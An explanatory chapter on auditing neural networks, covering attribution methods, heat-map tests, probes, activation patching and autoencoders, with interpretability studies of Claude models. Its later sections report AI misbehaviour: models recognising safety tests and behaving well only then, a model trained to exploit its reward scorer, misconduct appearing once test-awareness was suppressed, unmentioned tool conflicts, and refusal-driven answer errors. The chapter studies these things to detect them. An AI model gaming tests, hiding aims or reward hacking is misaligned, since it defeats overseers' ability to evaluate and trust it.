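The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations, so SHAP, the most popular software for this, usually estimates the Shapley values from a sample of them.

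The 40 and 30 hide the most important fact about this decision. Of the 70 points, 80 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 40 appear only when the high income and the expensive postcode occur together. The Shapley formula gives half of them to each. A different network that simply added 40 points for income and 30 for the postcode would get the same attribution:

| | Interacting network | Adding network |
|---|---|---|
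| Baseline | 10% | 10% |
| Income alone | 30% | 50% |
| Postcode alone | 20% | 40% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |
| Shapley values | 40 and 30 | 40 and 30 |

At a typical address, the interacting network would have refused this man and the adding network would have approved him. An auditor can tell which network she has from the four runs, but not from the Shapley values.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the auditor compares the man with a typical neighbour, who has the same postcode, the baseline is 20%. Income then gets all 60 points of the difference and the postcode gets none. Both attributions are correct, but an auditor who suspects that the network favours certain postcodes would miss that effect by using the neighbour as the baseline.

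SHAP's usual baseline is the training data, so it may combine the man's income with other people's postcodes, including combinations that hardly exist. A variant draws only realistic combinations, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that it can give a large share to an input the model ignores. This can happen when the ignored input is correlated with one the model uses.

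### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. Computing one exactly requires the network's weights, so an auditor who can only submit applications over the internet can't use this method without adapting it.

The plain gradient is misleading where the output has levelled off. Suppose a network's approval probability climbs from 10% at no income to 70% at €40,000 and then stays flat. For someone who earns €60,000 the gradient is zero, although income is the reason for the approval. Integrated gradients avoid this by moving in a straight line from the baseline x̄ to the real case x and averaging the gradient along the way:

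IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real case. In this example the slope is 1.5 points per €1,000 for the first two-thirds of the way and zero after that, so it averages 1 point per €1,000. Multiplying this average by 60 gives income its full 60 points.

The defaulter's case shows how integrated gradients differ from Shapley values. Suppose the network receives the postcode as a number, such as the local house price. Let a and b be how far his income and postcode have moved from the baseline, from 0 to 1. The formula 10 + 20a + 10b + 40ab fits the four probabilities in the table. Its integrated gradients are 40 for income and 30 for the postcode, the same as the Shapley values. But 10 + 20a + 10b + 40ab² fits the table equally well, and its integrated gradients are about 33 for income and 37 for the postcode. The order reverses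 because the two formulas give different probabilities for imaginary applicants between the typical one and the real one.

The baseline here is normally a single case, often with every input set to zero, which for an image means a black picture. The bracket in front of the integral is then zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no credit however much the network relies on them. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so if a network recognised a collapsed lung by the dark gap beside it, the gap would get almost none of the credit.

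### Why a correct attribution can mislead

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that both methods can fail at questions auditors often ask, such as whether more income would have helped. Their proof covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average baseline output. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own curve.

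For example, two networks that take income as their only input could both output 10% at a baseline of €20,000 and 40% at an applicant's €42,000. Completeness then requires the same attribution to income for both, +30 points. But one network's output is still rising at €42,000, while the other's peaked at €35,000 and is falling. Earning slightly more would help the applicant under the first network and hurt her under the second, and the two networks can't be told apart from the attribution.

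The theorem extends this to many inputs. A flexible enough network can combine any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution, by behaving differently on inputs far from the applicant's. Without further assumptions, an auditor who uses only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the model behaves near the applicant.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether a theorem about every possible network matters for the ones people train. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one input at a time around real cases to find the network's true response, then checked whether the attributions predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in nearly every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including the plain gradient, sometimes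 did much better on tables, but on images every method was about as bad as guessing.

Their alternative is to run the model many times. They calculate that if a network's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs could detect over 90% of real responses to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms. A computer doing 100 runs a second would finish in under four minutes.

Attributions can also change when the lender retrains its network. Income and the ratio of debt to income are often closely correlated, so one network may rely mainly on income and another on the ratio, with about equal accuracy. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such inputs can at once match how each network uses them, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. The order of importance was unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They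 recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties.

Averaging attributions across networks helps describe what matters in general, but it doesn't suit a path audit. Only one network approved the defaulter, and the average mostly describes networks that never processed his application. The auditor should compute attributions on the stored model. If the lender has kept only the training data and retrains from it, the main reason for the new network's decision may differ from the original's.

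### Heat maps from scrambled networks

For an image, software can colour each pixel by its attribution to make a heat map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network. They took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The randomised network can no longer recognise objects, so its heat maps should change if they depend on what the network had learned.

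Maps of the plain gradient changed, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's late layers. But maps from guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network the researchers destroyed. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any network, produced similar pictures.

Integrated gradients did better when measured by correlation than when judged by eye. Scrambling the network's top layers removed almost all correlation with the original signed attributions, but people could still make out the bird in the photograph. The formula multiplies the average gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image itself remains visible. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Someone looking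 at those networks' integrated gradients could still have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly overturned the earlier finding on guided backpropagation by showing that the result of the scrambling test depends on the images. When pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

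The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new design of image network and reported little similarity between the maps before and after scrambling the weights. The test is useful, but it rules out only one kind of failure, because a map that changes with the weights can still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Finding planted errors

A more demanding test is to build a faulty model on purpose and see whether the explanation reveals the fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy. The researchers then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with a map that credited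 only the background. On a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones about 0, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two scored below 0.08, although they did well against a more lenient map.

The methods were much less useful for detecting wrong labels. The researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images and compared each map with the one from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so an auditor would have had little chance of spotting the mislabelled images from the maps.

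Fifty-four people also acted as quality testers and rated dog-breed models from 1 (definitely don't sell) to 5 (definitely sell). Median ratings were 3 or 4 for a sound model, depending on the type of heat map, and 2 or 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. The maps seem to have raised doubts about that model, but some people still recommended it. Testers firmly rejected models with the other faults, mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. They might have relied more on the maps in a task where they couldn't judge the answers themselves.

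These researchers knew which fault to look for, but usually nobody knows this for a new system. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a false clue to one category, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the clue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that category.

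Heat maps usually highlighted a visible tag when the researchers showed the faulty network a tagged image. The trouble is that they also highlighted it for sound networks that ignored the tag. These are the similarity scores against a map that gives all the credit to the tag:

| Images | Method | Network uses the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
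| Hands | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog photographs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more strongly when the network wasn't using it than when it was. An auditor who sees the tag highlighted should therefore cover it and rerun the network before reporting a fault. None of the methods reliably revealed that a network was using the blur.

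With only untagged images, the auditor would have to notice something odd in the maps for those images. On hand X-rays without the tag, comparing the faulty network's maps with a sound network's gave scores of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, so the maps did differ. But an auditor has no sound network to compare against, and the maps of two sound networks might differ as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown clues after all. But it also compares faulty networks with sound ones, which helps researchers rank the methods more than it helps someone with a single suspect model.

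In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues warned half of the 200 participants about possible false clues. People who saw a faulty model without any explanation gave it a median rating of 4 out of 5. Those who saw heat maps gave it 3, whether or not they had been warned. The only group that gave it 2 had been warned and had a tool that measures how much a network depends on concepts the user names in advance.

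### Clinicians with a biased assistant

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI models that advised them were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays.

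| Help | Diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to +7.2, so they may not have helped. The clinicians judged written cases, and the loss may be larger or smaller on a ward. But the study is good evidence that a hospital can't count on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model.

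### A structured review at Oregon State

Explanations may work better if people have a procedure for using them. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested this at Oregon State University with 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken an AI class. They watched an AI player lose a simplified version of *StarCraft II* and looked for errors in its reasoning. Everyone saw the same diagrams, which showed the moves the AI player had considered, the results it predicted and its estimated chances of winning. The diagrams contained ten known errors, such as a prediction that a building would produce two new soldiers in a round when it could produce only one.

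Thirty-three people, chosen by coin toss, followed a procedure based on the US Army's after-action review. For each decision, they wrote down what the AI player had done, why they thought it did it and what they would change. They then worked through the diagram one row at a time, answering the same questions for each problem and labeling it if they wished. The other 32 only described what the AI player had done and then searched the diagram however they liked.

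| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real errors | 18% | 12% |

People with the procedure found nearly three times as many errors and did better on each of the ten. The paper says they were "almost six times as likely" to find a given error, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities.

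The review group also spent more time on the task, so some of the gain may have come from extra effort. Either way, the gain is large for a change that is easy to make. But even this group missed more than three-quarters of the errors, though the researchers had exaggerated some of them to make them easier to find. Several reviewers who compare findings would probably do better than one. Most of the group's reports were also false alarms, so someone has to check each report against the model.

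Newer work extends the idea but hasn't yet shown that it finds more errors in practice. In *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025), a person replays a game and asks a language model about an AI teammate's choices, such as why it kept chopping wood when the team had enough. The language model answers from a log of events, so a reviewer can check its answers against the log. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes regular reviews of AI failures in hospitals, modelled on the meetings at which doctors discuss deaths and complications. Nobody has yet tested that scheme in advance on real cases. The paper also warns that staff will tend to report only the near-misses in which they recognise AI's role.

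### False hope for patients, help for developers

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that doctors shouldn't rely on such explanations when treating a patient. A heat map may show that a network relied on one corner of a lung, but not whether it responded to a sign of disease there or to something irrelevant. Doctors tend to assume that it responded to what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather have hospitals test a model thoroughly on their own patients and elsewhere, and they oppose requiring explanations before a model can be used.

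Explanations can help the people who build models. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation tools. Most used them internally, to help engineers check that a model was behaving sensibly and to find false clues in the data. Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* describes how the computer scientist Fuxin Li used an explanation tool on a network that identified COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The tool showed that the network was partly using a large letter "R", which only marks the right side of the image.

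Such successes are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody reports the false clues that a tool failed to reveal. The letter "R" was also the kind of visible mark that heat maps reveal best. Interviews with engineers can show that they use the tools, but not how many faults go unnoticed.

Still, the two positions are closer than they sound, because Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for developing and auditing models. A developer who sees a heat map highlight the "R" can erase it from a thousand X-rays and count how many diagnoses change. If the heat map was wrong, she has lost only a few hours. A doctor with a patient waiting can't run that test, and may treat the patient for the wrong illness. The evidence supports using explanations to decide what to test, but gives little support for using them to decide whether to trust a single diagnosis. Explanations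 are therefore more useful to auditors, who can usually test them as a developer would, provided that they can rerun the model.

### Which method to use

The choice depends on what the auditor wants to know and how much access she has.

| Question | Method | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Did this wrong entry change the decision? | Correct it and rerun | Runs of the stored model |
| What is the least that would have changed it? | Search for the nearest reversal | Many runs, or the weights for a faster search |
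| Do two inputs matter only together? | Run the four combinations | Four runs and a baseline |
| Which of 200 inputs should I check first? | Shapley values, then rerun with the top few changed | Many runs and baseline data |
| Which part of an image should I examine? | A heat map, then cover that part and rerun | Usually the weights |
| Does the model use this tag anywhere? | Add and remove it across many cases | Many runs |

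For the loan that was never repaid, the auditor should first check the income on the form against the payslip. If the income was wrong, rerunning the network with the true figure will show whether the mistake changed the decision. If every entry was right, the four combinations of income and postcode show that the network gives a large bonus for a high income in an expensive postcode. The auditor should then run the network on other applicants with and without that combination to see how widely the bonus applies.

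An outsider who has only a single refusal letter can't use any of these methods. A lender that rents a model and can submit applications to it can use every method in the table that requires only running the model, until the supplier replaces it. The right to rerun old versions is therefore more useful to a lender than a built-in explanation feature, because an auditor can use reruns to check any explanation the supplier offers.

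## Tracing a computation inside a neural network

Rerunning a model on altered inputs can show which inputs affect the output, but not how the model computes the output from them. An auditor with the model's weights can also record its activations at each layer, or change them partway through a run.

Suppose the lender's language model now reads each file and recommends approval or refusal. It recommends refusing the applicant who moved to a sister company, although her employer's letter is in the file. The model's activations may not reflect that her employment was continuous, or they may contain that information without it affecting the recommendation. A clearer letter might fix the first problem but not the second. Finding the information in the activations doesn't prove that the model used it, so the auditor has to check both to tell the two problems apart.

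### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small readable model that an auditor trains on a network's activations. She might collect 1,000 old files, label each one by whether a letter shows continuous employment, run them through the language model and record the activations at one layer. She then fits a weighted sum that gives the log-odds of continuous employment, much as the pneumonia model gave the log-odds of death:

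log-odds = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the recorded activations, and the w's and b are the probe's weights. The language model doesn't change. If the probe is usually right about new files, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

That doesn't show that the language model uses it. Activations carry a lot of information that doesn't affect a particular output, such as whether a letter is formal or chatty. The probe may also have learned something else that correlates with the label. If most of the transfer letters came from one large employer, it may only recognise that employer's name. A good check is to train the same probe on the first layer, where the network has done very little processing. If it does almost as well there, the words in the file are probably enough to explain its success.

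### Activation patching

To show that a network uses some information, the auditor has to intervene. In activation patching, she runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and lets the network finish. Suppose the lender's model approves the applicant when the letter reads "transferred within the group" and refuses her when it reads "moved to our sister company". The log-odds of approval are +2 with the first wording and −1 with the second. The auditor starts the failing run, replaces the layer 10 activation at the letter's last token with the one from the working run, and gets +1.4. The normalised effect of this patch is

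(patched − failing) / (working − failing) = (1.4 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.8

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the working output. Here, most of the wording's effect on the output passes through that one activation. The auditor can repeat the test at other layers and tokens to trace the effect through the network. She still doesn't know what the activation represents, and the result applies only to this pair of letters.

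A patching test can miss parts that matter when the network has backup routes. Suppose two parts of the network each respond to the first wording, and either is enough for approval. Copying either part from the working run into the failing run then has an effect of 1. But if one part is copied from the failing run into the working run, the model still approves because the other part is intact. Anyone who ran only the second test would conclude that neither part matters.

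### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Probes and patches test ideas that the auditor already has. A sparse autoencoder can suggest new ones. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a combination of "features", of which only a few should be active at once:

f = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Vf + c

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, f gives the strength of each feature, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h from the features. W, V, b and c are weights, which researchers train by minimising

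‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activating many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then name each feature after reading the passages that activate it most. The name is their interpretation, and the reconstruction always leaves something out. Like a probe's output, an active feature shows that information is present. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers "steer" the network by raising or lowering the feature during a run.

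An attribution graph connects the features that led to one particular output. Each arrow estimates how much one feature contributed to a later one, roughly the first feature's strength multiplied by the gradient between them:

contribution of feature s to feature t ≈ fₛ × ∂fₜ/∂fₛ

The result is a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the chosen token. It is the closest equivalent to MYCIN's history tree for a neural network, but MYCIN recorded the steps it took, whereas the graph is an estimate and omits anything the features don't capture. An auditor should therefore check the graph by steering its important features.

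### Why Claude chose the wrong answers

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes from the company that makes the Claude language models, traces one error to its mechanism. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they began each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

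An accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing between two choices would give. If the model had reliably chosen the wrong answer, its accuracy would have been close to zero, so the harmful statement seems to have disrupted the choice rather than reversed it.

Language models choose such answers partly with attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and copies most from the tokens that match best. When Claude has to answer a multiple-choice question, some heads match a query feature for needing an answer with a key feature for correct answers. The researchers tested three explanations of what goes wrong:

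| Explanation | What should follow | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful statement changes which answer the model represents as correct | The "correct answer" feature is stronger on the wrong answer | It was still stronger on the right answer in 93% of cases |
| The heads select the right answer, and a later layer reverses the choice | The heads still attend mainly to the right answer | They gave both answers similar attention, often slightly more to the wrong one |
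| A refusal feature interferes with the heads | Suppressing the feature restores the right answer | Accuracy rose to 93% |

In the first test, the information was present but did not determine the output. This doesn't explain every case, because in 7% of them, or about nine questions, the feature was stronger on the wrong answer. Steering also left about nine questions wrong. They could be the same nine, but Anthropic doesn't say.

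The researchers call the refusal feature in the third test "refuse and redirect". In ordinary text, it is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers something else instead. The researchers measured how strongly pairs of features raise or lower a head's attention, using 1,000 random pairs for comparison. The pairing of "refuse and redirect" with a feature for harmful phrases was 3.4 standard deviations below the average, while its pairing with "correct answer" was negligible. The heads therefore attend less to the harmful-looking answer, which is often the correct one, even though "refuse and redirect" doesn't act against the "correct answer" feature directly.

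If this account were complete, suppressing the harm feature on the correct answer should also have fixed the error, but it did not do so consistently. Raising the harm feature on the wrong answer restored accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model may assess harm across many layers, so suppressing one feature isn't enough. They also note that their features did not capture part of the interaction.

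This explains most of how the error happens, but not where it came from. The base model, before it was trained to be an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements, so later training must have produced the behaviour or brought it out. Anthropic hasn't identified which training examples were responsible. Permanently suppressing the feature would be a poor fix because it would probably weaken Claude's response to genuinely harmful requests.

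### Explanations that a test could refute

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., May 2026) argues that an interpretation is useful for debugging only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. For example, the claim that a feature causes a wrong answer can be tested by suppressing the feature and checking whether the answer changes. Looking at a pattern of activations and reporting that the model is "thinking about danger" makes no prediction that could fail.

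Some researchers think many current interpretations fall short even when they involve intervening on the network. A feature may affect several behaviours at once, or the same intervention may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the real cause.

One example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to pick a grammatical gender. Suppose one unit determines the masculine form, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The unit could be responding to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's sex, which would not. The auditor can't tell which from the training data, and needs sentences where the person is a man or a doctor but not both, such as one about a male nurse.

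Anthropic's multiple-choice study meets this standard well. Its second explanation led to a clear prediction, which failed. The third passed its main test, but the failed test of the harm feature shows where the account is incomplete.

Lee, Liu and colleagues want features that keep their meaning in new settings, which may be a stricter standard than a path audit needs. They cite a refusal feature that was found in chat conversations but did not carry over to ordinary web text. An auditor tracing one bad answer in a chat can accept that limitation if the intervention works on that answer. If she proposes a repair that will affect everyone, she needs the feature to keep its meaning in other settings too.

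### Four attempts to correct medical errors

Researchers in the multiple-choice study found a mechanism and could switch it off. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether methods that work inside a network can correct mistakes in a medical task. The test used 400 descriptions of patients, half of them cases written by a doctor and half real messages from Medicaid patients. Doctors judged that 144 of the 400 contained a hazard that needed action. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, and Steerling-8B, which passes its calculation through 33,732 named medical concepts.

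Qwen's answers flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45% sensitivity), and Steerling's flagged 51 (35%). Yet a linear probe on one of Qwen's later layers separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used for the pneumonia models, so the probe ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge but mostly fails to act on it, and they put the gap between knowledge and action at 53 percentage points.

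The gap is real but probably much smaller than 53 points. That figure comes from subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC, which measure different things. The probe judged 96% of all 400 cases correctly, compared with 70% for Qwen's answers. Some of Qwen's correct answers were also counted as misses, because the researchers' software searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and overlooked others, such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better search raised Qwen's measured sensitivity to 73%.

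The probe may also owe its score to something other than medical knowledge. It already reached 0.96 at the first layer. And 132 of the 144 hazards were in the cases the doctor had written, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that could only recognise which cases a doctor had written would have an AUROC of

(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 = 0.83

This is well below 0.98, so the probe must have picked up something more. But the researchers would need to report the probe's score within each half to measure how much information about hazards the activations contain.

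They then tried to use the information to improve the answers. A useful method should correct many missed hazards without undoing many correct detections.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering in Steerling | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| The same with random concepts | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Sparse autoencoder steering in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
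| "Activation patching" in Qwen, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| The same, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Truthfulness vector in Qwen, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| The same, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

On the doctor-written cases, concept steering did more harm than good. Turning the hazard concepts off gave the best result, even though this should make a model miss more hazards, and steering random concepts did about as well. The corrections therefore seem to come from disturbing the model in any way.

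The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find 3,695 features associated with hazards, but amplifying the top 20 didn't change any of the model's answers. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But the autoencoder was weak. It was trained on only 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at a time, which is not very sparse. The complete lack of effect is also suspicious, because replacing a layer's activations with an imperfect reconstruction would normally alter at least a few answers, even with random features. A software fault that kept the change from reaching the model would produce the same result.

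The last two methods are nearly the same. Both add the average difference in activations between detected and missed hazards to the model's activations, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. Neither copies an activation from a matching run, so the study didn't test patching in the usual sense. At strength 1, the truthfulness vector did no better than a random direction, which corrected 7 cases and broke 7. At strength 5, it clearly did better, with a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction had a net loss of 6. The researchers ran out of computing time before making this comparison at strength 10.

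Even the best result, 19 corrected and 4 broken, may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same cases on which they tested it. The comparison also leaves out false alarms among the 256 harmless cases, so a model that told everyone to call an ambulance would correct every missed hazard with no penalty.

The study used two small models on one task, and larger models may organise information differently. The interventions in Qwen changed one layer at a time. The researchers didn't try attribution graphs, retraining or an autoencoder trained on a large body of text. They also looked for one adjustment that would fix all the misses, although the hazards fell into 18 categories, from anaphylaxis to breaches of privacy, and the misses may have had different causes. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, the model could answer every question, and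 the researchers had introduced a single disturbance themselves.

The results are good evidence against relying on steering as a quick repair. They are weaker evidence against diagnosis, because an auditor who finds a faulty mechanism can correct the training data or the instructions instead of steering. Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe to flag doubtful cases for a person to review, which doesn't require steering. A hospital should first check whether a simple model that reads the patient's message works as well, since the probe's score at the first layer suggests that it might.

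### Natural language autoencoders

A probe answers one question, and a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features that somebody has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool in May 2026 that turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. It consists of two altered copies of the language model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Researchers train the two together and score them by

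1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The trained tools score between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good score shows that the text carries much of what was in the activation, but not that each sentence is true. The descriptions often include invented details. One, for a couplet about a rabbit, quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check only claims about the text the model was reading. Claims about its reasoning are harder to verify, and the first copy is also an opaque model that may add its own inferences.

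Editing a description of a model's activations tests whether the model uses the information described. In one experiment, the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. The model then gave odd numbers far more often than after a random change, which is evidence that it had used the information about the reward. However, the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

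The tool is also slow. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt containing the word "vodka". That word did not seem to be the cause, because the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned Russian before it appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the descriptions referred to that language long before the reply began, and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

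This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is a strong check because the examples exist whether or not the tool's descriptions are right. Proving that these examples caused the behaviour would require another test, such as retraining the model without them.

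In another case, Claude worked on a sum whose answer was 491, using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the model read the question, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92 from the tool's output. Some descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph can't show whether that interpretation is right.

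The audit also found signs that Claude recognised some safety tests as tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, and in fewer than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the test is a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

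Nobody can observe directly whether a model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed as expected. They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic, and the measure fell or stayed the same in all 11. They also steered the model towards or away from representing the situation as a test, and the measure rose or fell accordingly. But the measure missed some cases in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, where it gave a lower figure than a count of the times Claude wrote that it might be in a test. This was apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. The measure is therefore useful for comparing tests, but doesn't give the true rate for any one of them.

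In a separate experiment, researchers knew what an audit should find because they had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. An AI auditor then tried to discover this aim without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other tools for looking inside the model. The autoencoders clearly helped, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed some of the model's odd habits but not the aim behind them.

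Anthropic built the tool and used it to audit its own model. An outside auditor with only the model's weights might have guessed that badly translated training examples caused the Russian replies, but could not have searched the training data for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code, along with autoencoders for several models with public weights, so others can at least test the method.

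### Why research teams changed course

These tools came largely from an ambitious programme to reverse-engineer neural networks by breaking each network into understandable parts and explaining how those parts produce everything it does. Two leading teams have since moved away from that goal. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that one of them, at Google DeepMind, would concentrate on practical safety problems and judge its methods by how well they solved them.

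Some researchers were disappointed by progress towards fully understanding neural networks, including their own. Sparse autoencoders still made large errors when reconstructing a network's activations. Networks could also compensate for damage, so disabling a part that normally mattered might have no visible effect. Most existing methods struggled with the behaviours of most interest, which now involved large models that took many steps and used outside tools.

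The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how well the autoencoders rebuilt activations with few features. Those scores improved, but nobody could tell how useful a given improvement was. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that probes built on the features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, and this turned out to be mostly false. The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but it would rather collect relevant examples when the question is already clear.

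The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misconduct in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, misconduct appeared in about 8% of cases. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Even a partial understanding of the model was enough to show that the tests could not be trusted.

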